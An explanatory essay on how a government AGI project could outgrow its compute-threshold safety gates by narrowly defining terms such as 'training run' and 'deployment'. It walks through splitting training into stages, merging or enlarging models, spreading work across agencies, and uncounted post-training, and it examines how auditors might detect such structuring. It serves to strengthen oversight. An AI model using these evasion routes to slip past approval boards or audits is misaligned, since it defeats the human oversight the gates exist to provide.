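# How a government AI project could scale past its own safety gates by redefining their terms

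## What a safety gate is and why its definitions matter

A safety gate is a rule that stops a project from taking a stated step until a named body has approved it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, will not license a commercial reactor to operate until there are emergency plans for the plant and the surrounding area. Some proposals for a government-run project to build advanced AI include similar gates. The project could not train or deploy a more powerful model until a board had studied the evidence that this was safe and voted to approve it. As far as is publicly known, no state has yet used such a gate for an AI project.

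A safety gate applies only to the activities its wording covers. "Training run", "deployment" and "evaluation" are engineers' terms, loose enough for daily work, and the activities they name have no clear boundaries between them. Someone therefore has to decide which jobs in the data centre the gate covers. If the project's managers define the terms narrowly, the project can grow past the point where the gate should have stopped it, and an auditor checking the rule line by line would find no violation.

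### A government project to build AGI

Such a project usually aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some definitions of AGI are more demanding than others. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a draft plan from the research organisation Forethought, uses a demanding one. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can, and do it more cheaply.

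In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress set up, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation to Congress that year (The Washington Times, 2024). Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines the legal route, the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct scarce supplies to those contracts. A project might therefore take the computing power that other developers need without nationalising any company. The Act's reach is disputed, and so is the wartime analogy. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, but officials keep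 making them. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

A government would probably direct such a project, using companies' engineers and data centres under contract. The contracts matter because they are one of the places where the term "training run" is defined.

### Training compute and safety cases

A model acquires its abilities through training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers (its weights) to fit data. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For example, if a chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a hundred thousand such chips perform 10^20 a second and reach 10^27 in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A board can calculate this total before training starts from the number of chips and the length of the booking, which is a major reason to use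 compute as a measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to require companies to tell the government about plans to train a model above 10^26 FLOP and to disclose the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of compute. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore prefers "effective compute", which adjusts for these gains. If a new method doubles the efficiency of training, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^27. This measure is closer to what people worry about. But unlike a plain count of FLOP, it requires someone to estimate how much the new method improves efficiency, and the people best placed to do so are the ones who want to use the method.

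A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer has to show that the risk falls below a limit set by someone else, and it is not enough that nobody has found a fault. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the model from nuclear regulation, where reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, the evidence might come from a thorough understanding of a model's inner workings or from mathematical proof. The case should also include a plan for emergencies once the model is in use.

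Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that, as of 2025, nobody could write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than those that already existed, so a project that kept to the standard would probably have to pause, and nobody could tell for how long. Because the pause could last years, people would have a strong motive to look for a way around the gate.

### Four checkpoints and a board

The Hastings-Woodhouse design puts a civilian-led Board of technical experts over the project, with legal powers that come from an act of Congress. The technical teams must bring the Board a safety case at four points in the life of a single model:

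1. Before pre-training, the first large training run, once the plans for it are final.
2. After pre-training and before post-training, the later stages (fine-tuning, for example) that improve the model at particular tasks and add safety features.
3. Before internal deployment, when the project puts the model to work inside its own organisation, perhaps on AI research. The Board may allow some uses and refuse others.
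4. Before each expansion of permissions, such as access to further systems, data or computing power.

The project may continue past each safety gate only if a supermajority of the Board votes for it. If the teams cannot make the case for continuing, the model does not advance, even if the only reason is that the science is not good enough yet.

In addition to the votes, the project has its technical teams report to leadership at regular intervals, say every quarter. They also report each time effective compute has grown by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability from a list drawn up in advance. The abilities that trigger a report should be well below those that trigger a halt, to leave room for error.

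The choice of factor greatly affects how often a project must report. According to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), when companies set similar rules for repeating their own safety tests, OpenAI chose a twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic fourfold and Google DeepMind sixfold. If a project's effective compute grows a hundredfold, the twofold rule triggers six rounds of reports, the fourfold rule three and the sixfold rule two.

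Even a design this careful leaves room to argue over its wording. The list of checkpoints requires every model to go to the Board before pre-training. But a later passage describes the Board's main power as approving "the training of a large model at a new compute threshold". Under that wording, a second run of a size the Board had already approved might not need a vote.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the project could keep the supermajority for weighty decisions and use a simple majority for lower-risk, reversible ones, such as changes to the reporting requirements. But those requirements contain the compute factor and the list of dangerous abilities, which determine what reaches the Board. Changing what counts as alarming would then take fewer votes than approving an alarming model.

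### The four parts of a gate

Any safety gate has four parts: the thing it regulates, the measure it applies to that thing, the event that brings it into force (the trigger), and the exemptions. Biden's executive order regulated AI models, measured their training compute in FLOP, and applied when a company planned a large enough training run.

The rule below is invented. No government or company has adopted it, and it is much cruder than the Hastings-Woodhouse scheme, but it is short enough to test readings against. Call it the sample gate:

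> No training run above 10^27 FLOP, and no deployment of the resulting model, without a safety case approved by the board.

| Part | In the sample gate | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated | A training run, and deployment of the resulting model | Whether two linked jobs make one run or two |
| Measure | FLOP, with the line at 10^27 | Which stages of training go into the count |
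| Trigger | A run above the line, or deployment of its product | Whether use inside the project is deployment |
| Exemptions | None in the text | Whether tests and trial runs fall outside anyway |

The second half of the sentence depends on the first. "The resulting model" means the model produced by a run above 10^27 FLOP, so if the project's lawyers conclude that no such run took place, there is no resulting model and its deployment needs no approval. Capability evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, are required only as evidence for the safety case, so they aren't required when the safety case isn't. One narrow reading of "training run" therefore removes the requirements for a safety case, capability evaluations and deployment approval.

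### Breaking, waiving and redefining

Suppose the project wants to use 2 × 10^27 FLOP on a new model and has no safety case. It could start anyway, which would be a violation. The board, or whoever has power over the board, could openly set the gate aside, which would be a waiver. Or somebody could use a redefinition loophole, which is a reading of the gate's terms under which it never applied. For example, they could say the work is really two runs of 10^27 FLOP each, neither of which is "above" the gate's threshold.

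Any danger from the computation is the same in all three cases, but the cases differ in what other people can find out and object to. After a violation, an auditor or a worried engineer can point to the breach. After a waiver, the record shows who made the decision, and a later inquiry can judge whether the reasons were good. Companies have sometimes written the possibility of a waiver into their rules beforehand. Anthropic's published safety policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, allowed the company to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

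The only record of a redefinition may be a line in a planning document. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an internal audit team to check whether people follow the safety protocols, and in the example above the team could truthfully report that they had. The team would also judge whether the protocols work, which gives it a better chance of noticing the redefinition, but it would have to look for runs that the paperwork placed outside the gate.

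Definitions can also determine whose approval a decision needs. In the international project that Forethought sketches, the United States holds 52% of the votes, and most decisions need a simple majority. Deployment decisions need two-thirds of the votes, plus the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If a new use of a model doesn't count as a "deployment decision", the United States can approve it alone.

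This can happen without bad faith. Research teams constantly run small training jobs to tune settings, find bugs or test the effect of removing a component. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the Board concentrate on the largest, frontier-pushing model, where the greatest risks are likely to arise. That seems right, since having to vote on every debugging run would stall the project. But suppose the engineers always make their trial runs 5% of the size of the main one. When the main run takes 10^27 FLOP, a trial takes 5 × 10^25, which is no cause for concern. A few years later the main run takes 3 × 10^28 and a trial takes 1.5 × 10^27, which is over the threshold. The engineers still call it a trial out of habit, so a model big enough to need a safety case is trained without one.

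This kind of drift looks much the same from outside as deliberate evasion, and the people involved may not be sure which they are doing. A gate that worked only against deliberate evasion would miss the honest cases, which could easily be more common.

### Why a state project is a special case

Companies face the same temptations, but when a company reads a legal rule in its own favour, a regulator or court can disagree. In a state project, the government that wants the model may also write the gate's rules, choose the board and employ the lawyers who advise on what "training run" means. Governments have reinterpreted their own limits before.

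Hastings-Woodhouse tries to avoid this circularity by having Congress create the Board. The President would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, as with two nuclear safety bodies. One of those, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department must answer but need not follow. The AGI Board's decisions would be binding, but its power to approve large runs does not determine who decides whether a given job counts as one.

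Official vocabulary can also change quickly. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The order changed a label, and there is no sign that anyone meant it to loosen a safety rule.

Secrecy makes a strained reading harder to challenge. An AGI project would guard its data centres and plans closely. The Defense Department's inspector general must publish regular findings, but the public version omits anything that might threaten national security, which could easily include a definition. Staff who know about the definition may have little protection if they report it. Existing law shields contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that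 people could show this for AI risks, whose nature and timing are so uncertain. An engineer who complained that the legal office had read a term too narrowly would find it even harder to show. The proposed remedy is to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

A company eventually has to sell something, which exposes its model to customers and outside testers. A government doesn't need to sell its model, and could get most of what it wanted by using it internally for intelligence work, forecasting or building the next model. If "deployment" in the sample gate means release to the public, the second half of the gate might never come into force.

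A single national project would not have to race other American developers. Hastings-Woodhouse counts this as a real advantage, because one set of thresholds could apply to everyone and no developer would gain by having the laxest. But the project would still have foreign rivals, and when tests are inconclusive, fear of being overtaken may lead it to accept some risk of catastrophe. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of their own haste. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, says a US national project could impose safeguards centrally, but still rates its risk of losing control of AI as high and lists an arms race among the drawbacks. The team favours an international halt, so it is not a neutral judge of national projects, but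 it plausibly argues that racing leaves less time for caution and makes people worse at noticing signs of danger. A board under that pressure, facing a safety case that nobody knows how to write, would be tempted to choose a definition that lets the project continue.

### The accord and the Genesis Mission

In the United States, the most prominent current AI safety commitments apply to companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee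 of the company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

In early December the companies agreed on dates. They are to form the safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The four layers consist of monitoring, checking and reporting. They do not require anyone's approval for a training run, and they do not cover a model that the government might train for itself.

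The US government has a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, though it is not an attempt to build AGI. President Trump launched it in November 2025. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, November 2026), the Department of Energy leads it under Darío Gil, and the aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) describes it as a $5 billion programme. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports 297 projects in the first year, with the latest awards going to work that includes fusion, enzyme design and running particle accelerators.

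Genesis has no published safety gate of the Hastings-Woodhouse kind. The Department of Energy's April 2026 factsheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, lists safety among the qualities its benchmarks test, but doesn't mention any approval a model needs before training or use. The department is developing the first of its open models with the company Arcee. It reviews outside contributions to these models through "five gates" that include scientific fit, rights and technical integration, but it uses these gates to choose data and partners.

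The factsheet also says the department gets its most capable systems by building agents on the best reasoning models from American companies, and by tuning frontier models for its own work and for the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. A company has already paid for the expensive first stage of training before the department begins. If the sample gate applied to Genesis, and "training run" meant a run that the government itself carried out, the count for a tuned model would start at the tuning and leave out most of the compute that went into the model.

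## What counts as one training run

The sample gate's limit applies to "a training run", a term with no settled meaning. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, the field has no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, which produces the model's weights. They leave out the test runs before it and any fine-tuning after it, so a manager who does the same when applying the gate is following common practice.

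A limit on each run doesn't limit the total compute used to train a model. If each run can use up to 10^27 FLOP and any number of runs can feed into the same model, n runs allow n × 10^27 FLOP. A project can divide the work in at least four ways: by training the same weights in stages, training several models and combining them, enlarging an existing model, or sharing the work among agencies, contractors and sites.

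### Training in stages

During a long run, the software regularly saves the model's weights as a checkpoint. If the hardware fails, engineers restart from the last checkpoint instead of the beginning. A large run is therefore already a chain of jobs, and where one run ends and another starts depends largely on how people describe the work in the plan.

Suppose the project trains a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, stops to study the results, and resumes from the saved weights with fresh data for another 4 × 10^26. It later adds a third stage in the same way. On a cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second, each stage takes about 46 days. Each stage uses 40% of what the sample gate allows, but the final weights have had 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP of training, 20% over the limit. Apart from some inefficiency in stopping and restarting, the result is about the same as that of a single run of that size.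 Ten such stages would total 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare splitting a training run to structuring in finance, where people break a large transaction into pieces that each fall below the reporting limit. The arithmetic is the same, but financial structuring is deliberate, while a research team might train in three stages only because its budget arrived in three parts.

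Some developers may stop doing separate training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes a possible move to continuous training, in which a developer keeps updating one model and compute builds up with no clear start or end. A gate that mentions only "a training run" would be very hard to apply to such a model. The study suggests that a developer should notify the regulator when it commits to a programme that will cross the threshold within a set period.

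### Combining separately trained models

Engineers can merge two models of the same shape by averaging their weights. For example, the project might train a base model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, make two copies, and train one on code and the other on biology, using another 3 × 10^26 FLOP for each. Each copy's training then totals 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is under the limit. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the separate training of each copy, so the merged model's total would be 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

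They acknowledge that this sum overstates what merging achieves, because a merged model doesn't gain ability in proportion to the compute behind its parts. They also worry that strict counting could discourage merging, a useful technique that is already standard practice at some developers. Overcounting seems tolerable for a safety gate. It leads to a safety case that turns out to be unnecessary, and the board can take the merged model's weakness into account when it reads the case.

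Erben and colleagues make an exception for a "mixture of experts", a model built from several subnetworks, only some of which process any given input. They suggest counting only the largest part if a developer assembles one from existing models. Three experts of 4 × 10^26 FLOP each would then count as 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The researchers concede that a developer could hide compute this way. They had seen no sign of it and chose the rule because it was practical, but said regulators might have to switch to adding everything up. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do add everything up, including the compute behind any weights that a developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point.

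A project could also leave the models separate and send each question to whichever model is best at answering it. Erben and colleagues wouldn't add the models' compute together in that case, because no weights change and the group rarely gains an ability that none of the individual models has.

### Enlarging a trained model

In model expansion, engineers use a small trained model to set some of the starting weights of a larger one, which then learns faster than a model trained from scratch. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) collect studies of the technique and report compute savings of 20 to 76%.

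The studies behind this range date from 2022 to 2024. Near the bottom, Shen and colleagues (2022) saved up to 22% by training language models in stages of increasing size. At the top, Pan and colleagues (2023) saved 76.4% on DeiT-B, an image classifier. The same method saved 39.2% on BERT-Base, an early language model. Both models have around a hundred million parameters (weights), thousands of times fewer than the largest models today. Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that estimates of this kind come from experiments that weren't designed to measure the savings exactly. The range therefore shows that expansion can save a lot of compute, but is weak evidence of how much it would save near 10^27 FLOP.

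Expanding a model raises two problems for the sample gate. The first, which also arises with stages, is that the total compute can exceed the limit even though neither run does. If the small model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and training the enlarged one took 9 × 10^26, the total is 1.2 × 10^27. Adding the compute from both runs solves this.

Even when the compute is added up, an expanded model can stay under the limit and still match one that would have exceeded it. If expansion saves a fraction s of the compute, 10^27 FLOP can produce a model that would otherwise have taken 10^27 / (1 − s). That is 1.25 × 10^27 with a 20% saving and about 4.2 × 10^27 with a 76% saving. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models to half its usual value, or to a fifth if regulators want to be cautious. The threshold in the sample gate would fall to 5 × 10^26 or 2 × 10^26.

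The reasoning for a special threshold is sound, but the threshold would create another term to argue over, since someone has to decide which models count as "expanded". It would also single out one efficient method when any better algorithm has the same effect. It seems simpler to add up the FLOP for expanded models as for any others, and to account for efficiency through effective compute or tests of what the model can do.

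### Agencies, contractors and sites

A government project is likely to involve several organisations. A national laboratory might train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a contractor might continue the training on its own cluster with another 5 × 10^26, and an intelligence agency might add 2 × 10^26 on classified data. The total is 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. But each organisation has its own contract and records, and each could truthfully report that it never carried out a run above the limit.

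The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) partly address this by treating later training by the original developer, or on its behalf, as work on the same model. That would normally include training by a contractor on the developer's orders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that an independent organisation takes on a developer's duties only if its training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model, and that this test never applies to the original developer.

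The one-third rule is reasonable for its purpose, which is to spare small companies that adapt other people's models, but it would leave a large gap in a government project. Suppose a company had trained a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP. An agency that counted as independent could add 3 × 10^26, exactly a third, and reach 1.2 × 10^27 without becoming responsible for a new model. Government lawyers could argue either way about whether two agencies under the same president are independent of each other.

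Several sites can also train one model at the same time. Each site holds a copy, trains it on different data, and regularly exchanges updates with the others. Most engineers would call this one run, though the records at each site might show only a local job.

### Abandoned and experimental runs

Developers run many experiments before a large run, and some large runs fail. Erben and colleagues would count only the training that led to the final model. They argue that a failed branch contributes to general knowledge, much as a published paper does. The European Commission similarly excludes exploratory research when its only benefit is what people learned from it. But if a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

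These exclusions make sense in a law about products, since an abandoned model never reaches a customer. They fit a safety gate less well, because staff can still use an abandoned model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP until someone deletes it. The sample gate is stricter here than a rule that counts only the compute behind the final model. It forbids any run above 10^27 FLOP without approval, whether or not the project keeps the result.

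Adding every experiment to the final model's total would be misleading. Forty experiments of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each add up to 2 × 10^27, but no single model has had more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training. The fairest approach is probably to give every model its own count, including those the project abandons, and to carry the count over if anyone reuses the weights, so that calling a model "abandoned" doesn't lower the total.

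### How existing laws count

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares several legal definitions. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, now revoked, covered any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. The order applied this limit to the model, which is better than applying it to the training run, but did not require adding up the compute used in different stages. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that it was unclear whether fine-tuning or expansion counted. The Commerce Department was supposed to write more detailed technical conditions, which could have settled this question.

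California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed later training only for models it already covered. Its final version applied to a model "created by fine-tuning a covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A developer who trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then added another 9 × 10^25 would probably have avoided the bill's requirements, because the original model was not covered. The bill also let developers estimate the cost themselves, as long as they assessed it "reasonably".

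SB 53, the California law that followed in 2025, comes closer to solving the problem. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. People could still dispute which modifications are "material" and, when several organisations share the work, which of them is "the developer".

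The EU's AI Act has the broadest wording. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, the total includes "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

The word "cumulative" means that a developer must add stages together, but it doesn't define when one model ends and another begins. The Commission's guidelines start the model's life at the large pre-training run. Any later work by or for the same developer "forms part of the same model’s lifecycle", even after release. This also helps clarify that the count continues after release, though the phrase "before deployment" in the recital might suggest otherwise. Developers must estimate the total before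 the large run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in use, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold.

| Rule | Words that decide the count | Three stages on the same weights, each at 40% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample gate | "training run above 10^27 FLOP" | Not added, on a narrow reading |
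| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | "trained using a quantity of computing power" | Unclear |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "created by fine-tuning a covered model" | Probably not added |
| SB 53 | Original run plus later material modifications | Added |
| EU AI Act | "cumulative amount of computation" | Added |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the law authoritatively. The guidelines also allow a 30% error in a developer's compute estimate. A project that reported 9 × 10^26 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10^27, which is over the sample gate's limit. That margin may be fine for a law that requires notification and risk management, but it's large for a rule that decides whether training can go ahead. A project could account for it by requiring approval whenever the top of the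 estimated range exceeds the limit.

### Checking a declared count

Once a rule specifies which compute to count, someone has to check the total. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers calculate it in two ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed the chips actually achieve. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips that reach 10^27 FLOP, each chip might have a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40% of it. The other method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training a standard language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 2 × 10^12 parameters trained on 8.3 × 10^13 tokens would also take about 10^27 operations.

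If the declared number of chips implies 10^27 FLOP and the declared model implies only 2 × 10^26, the inspector has reason to ask what else the chips were doing. But the two estimates often differ for innocent reasons. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. That threshold could catch a developer who hid most of a run, but not one who used 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and declared 10^27.

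Even the method of averaging the two estimates can decide whether a gate applies. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is always slightly lower. Suppose the two estimates are 8.5 × 10^26 and 1.19 × 10^27, a typical 1.4-fold gap. The geometric mean is about 1.006 × 10^27, just over the sample gate's limit, and the harmonic mean is about 9.92 × 10^26, just under it, so the rule needs to name the formula in advance.

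An inspector can also compare the declared figure with outside evidence. Electricity use gives an independent estimate of how long the chips were running. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected, which at least sets an upper limit on the size of a run. Since more compute usually makes a model better, a model that does much better on benchmarks than its declared compute would predict deserves a closer look. None of this evidence is conclusive, and Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a developer's own figures can't reliably expose fraud unless the inspector or a trusted third party has access to the hardware.

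Finding a run that nobody declared is a separate problem. Erben and colleagues discuss several methods:

- Cloud companies could have to identify any customer who rents more than a set amount of computing power, as banks must identify their customers.
- Regulators could keep a map of large clusters and their owners, using company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy data. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations a second.
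- Staff could report breaches through protected channels.
- Chips could eventually log their own activity for inspectors to read, though the technology wasn't ready when the study appeared.

For the EU, the main obstacle is that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. A national project wouldn't have this problem, because the government could order its own data centres and contractors to hand over their records. But the inspector would work for the same government, so they would need a right of access that the project's managers could not withdraw.

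### Detecting linked jobs

Seferis and Fist ask whether cloud companies could tell when several smaller jobs belong to one large training effort. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that these companies know who their customers are, and that they already record, or could record, each job's compute, speed and network traffic without reading its code or data. They also assume that the companies would share information about large jobs with each other or a regulator.

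Their method has two steps. The first sorts jobs by total compute, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. The system marks a job as training if it exceeds the chosen levels for all three, and as possible training if it exceeds one or two. The level for total compute has to be well below the legal limit, because a training run may be split into small jobs. They suggest 10^24 for a limit of 10^26 operations, so the equivalent for the sample gate would be 10^25.

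The second step covers all of one customer's possible training jobs over different periods. It adds up jobs that follow one another and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, an inspector reviews them. In the three-stage example, the system would add the three jobs and flag a total of 1.2 × 10^27.

The speed limit is meant to catch an effort before it finishes. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that training a frontier model without exceeding it would take at least three years, by which time the frontier should have advanced. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in three years takes about 10^19 operations a second, roughly a tenth of the speed of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, and anything faster would attract attention.

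Seferis and Fist conclude that the method would work against every kind of splitting they consider except one. If separate parts of a model could train while exchanging almost no data, the records would contain little to link them. The experiments they cite reduced communication by a factor of about 500, but with models of up to a billion parameters and only four servers of eight chips each. They argue that at frontier scale, even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic.

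Seferis and Fist haven't tested the method on real jobs, so their argument rests on assumptions. The public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training, so nobody knows how many false alarms the system would produce. Seferis and Fist accept a high number because few customers are large enough to trigger one. Record sharing between companies exists only in part, and sharing across borders would depend on international agreement. The method also works one customer at a time, so a government project would have to register its agencies and contractors as a single customer for the totals to be correct.

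If the project redefines what counts as one training run, though, the three stages may already be in its own job records, where any auditor can see them. Auditors can use detection methods to establish that the stages produced one set of weights, but whether that matters depends on how the gate is worded.

### Adding up by model and by project

The following draft replaces the first half of the sample gate. Like the original, it is invented:

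> A model's training compute is all the compute used to train its weights, by any organisation at any site, including the compute behind any earlier weights it reuses. The board must approve a new safety case before any training takes this total above 10^27 FLOP or, if the board has already approved a higher total, above that higher total. Every quarter, the project must report all its training compute to the board, including experiments and abandoned runs.

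Under this wording, the model trained in three stages has used 8 × 10^26 FLOP after the second stage. The third stage would have to stop halfway unless the board had approved a safety case. The merged model, the enlarged model and the model that passes between agencies each total 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and also need approval. If the project starts from a company's model, the compute used to train that model counts too. If the company refuses to disclose the figure, the project would have to use a high estimate.

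The phrase about "a higher total" is there because a model crosses 10^27 only once, so the board's first approval would otherwise cover any amount of further training. Under this wording, the board could approve a model at 1.2 × 10^27 and allow it to grow to 1.3 × 10^27, so engineers could fix bugs and try small changes without a new vote.

The project total lets the board compare the compute a project reports with what its hardware can perform. A cluster that sustains 10^20 operations a second performs about 3.2 × 10^27 in a year. If the project attributes 2 × 10^27 to training and 5 × 10^26 to running its models, the board can ask what happened to the other 7 × 10^26. Idle time and repairs will account for some of it, but it is enough compute for a large undeclared stage. The total shouldn't require a vote by itself, since many small experiments can add up to a large number without producing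 a powerful model.

To count this way, the project would have to record which weights each job started from, which weights it produced and how much compute it used. Erben and colleagues expect that a legal duty would require more rigorous accounting than companies may do internally now. To reduce the burden, they would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of a model's compute. They generally wouldn't count those activities either, unless the regulator asked. That would be too generous for the sample gate, because the project could train a model with 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, leave out almost 20% and report about 9.6 × 10^26. The project could simplify the paperwork for small jobs, but it should still add their compute to the total.

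The project could do this by having its job scheduler record everything automatically and asking for a signed form only when a job uses more than 10^25 FLOP, which is 1% of the limit. A cluster that performs 3.2 × 10^27 operations a year could run at most 320 jobs of that size in a year, so staff would sign at most about one form a day. A researcher testing an idea with 10^22 FLOP wouldn't fill in anything, but would have to use the project's scheduler and register any copy of the weights made to another machine. Some researchers would find that irritating, and the project would need someone to chase missing records.

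## Post-training and distillation

If the project counts only pre-training, as compute estimates usually do, it leaves out fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The draft rule above includes both by adding every stage together, but it doesn't cover distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Because the new model starts with new weights, its total doesn't include the larger model's compute.

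### The growing share of post-training

Leaving post-training out of a count of training compute used to make little difference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major AI regulation then in force or in draft was based on the assumption that larger pre-training runs would remain the main source of progress.

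Post-training has since grown. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on pre-training the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to split a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for models with 680 million. Small departures from the best split made little difference, so the exact percentages matter less than the rise. Frontier models are perhaps a thousand times larger, and the trend may not hold at that size.

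The highest figure comes from Composer 2.5, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in 2026. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and put 85% of the compute budget into additional training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Cursor's announcement, *Composer 2.5*, says the previous version used the same base. Cursor didn't train a base model from scratch for either version, so a gate on pre-training could have missed both.

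Suppose the government project pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, 90% of what the sample gate allows. If post-training takes a share s of all the compute, the true total is 9 × 10^26 / (1 − s).

| Share in post-training | Where the share comes from | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Upper end when the EU drafted its AI Act (Epoch AI) | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 17% | DeepSeek's R1-Zero (Epoch AI) | 1.08 × 10^27 |
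| 28% | Best split at 680 million parameters (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*) | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| 85% | Composer 2.5 (The Decoder) | 6.0 × 10^27 |

The last row treats Cursor's 85% as a share of everything that went into the model, including Moonshot's part.

In 2025 Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training, the post-training that teaches a model to work through problems, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Growth that fast can't last, because reasoning training would soon need every chip a developer has. But if it starts at 10% of pre-training compute, it needs only one more tenfold increase to match pre-training.

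### Large gains from little compute

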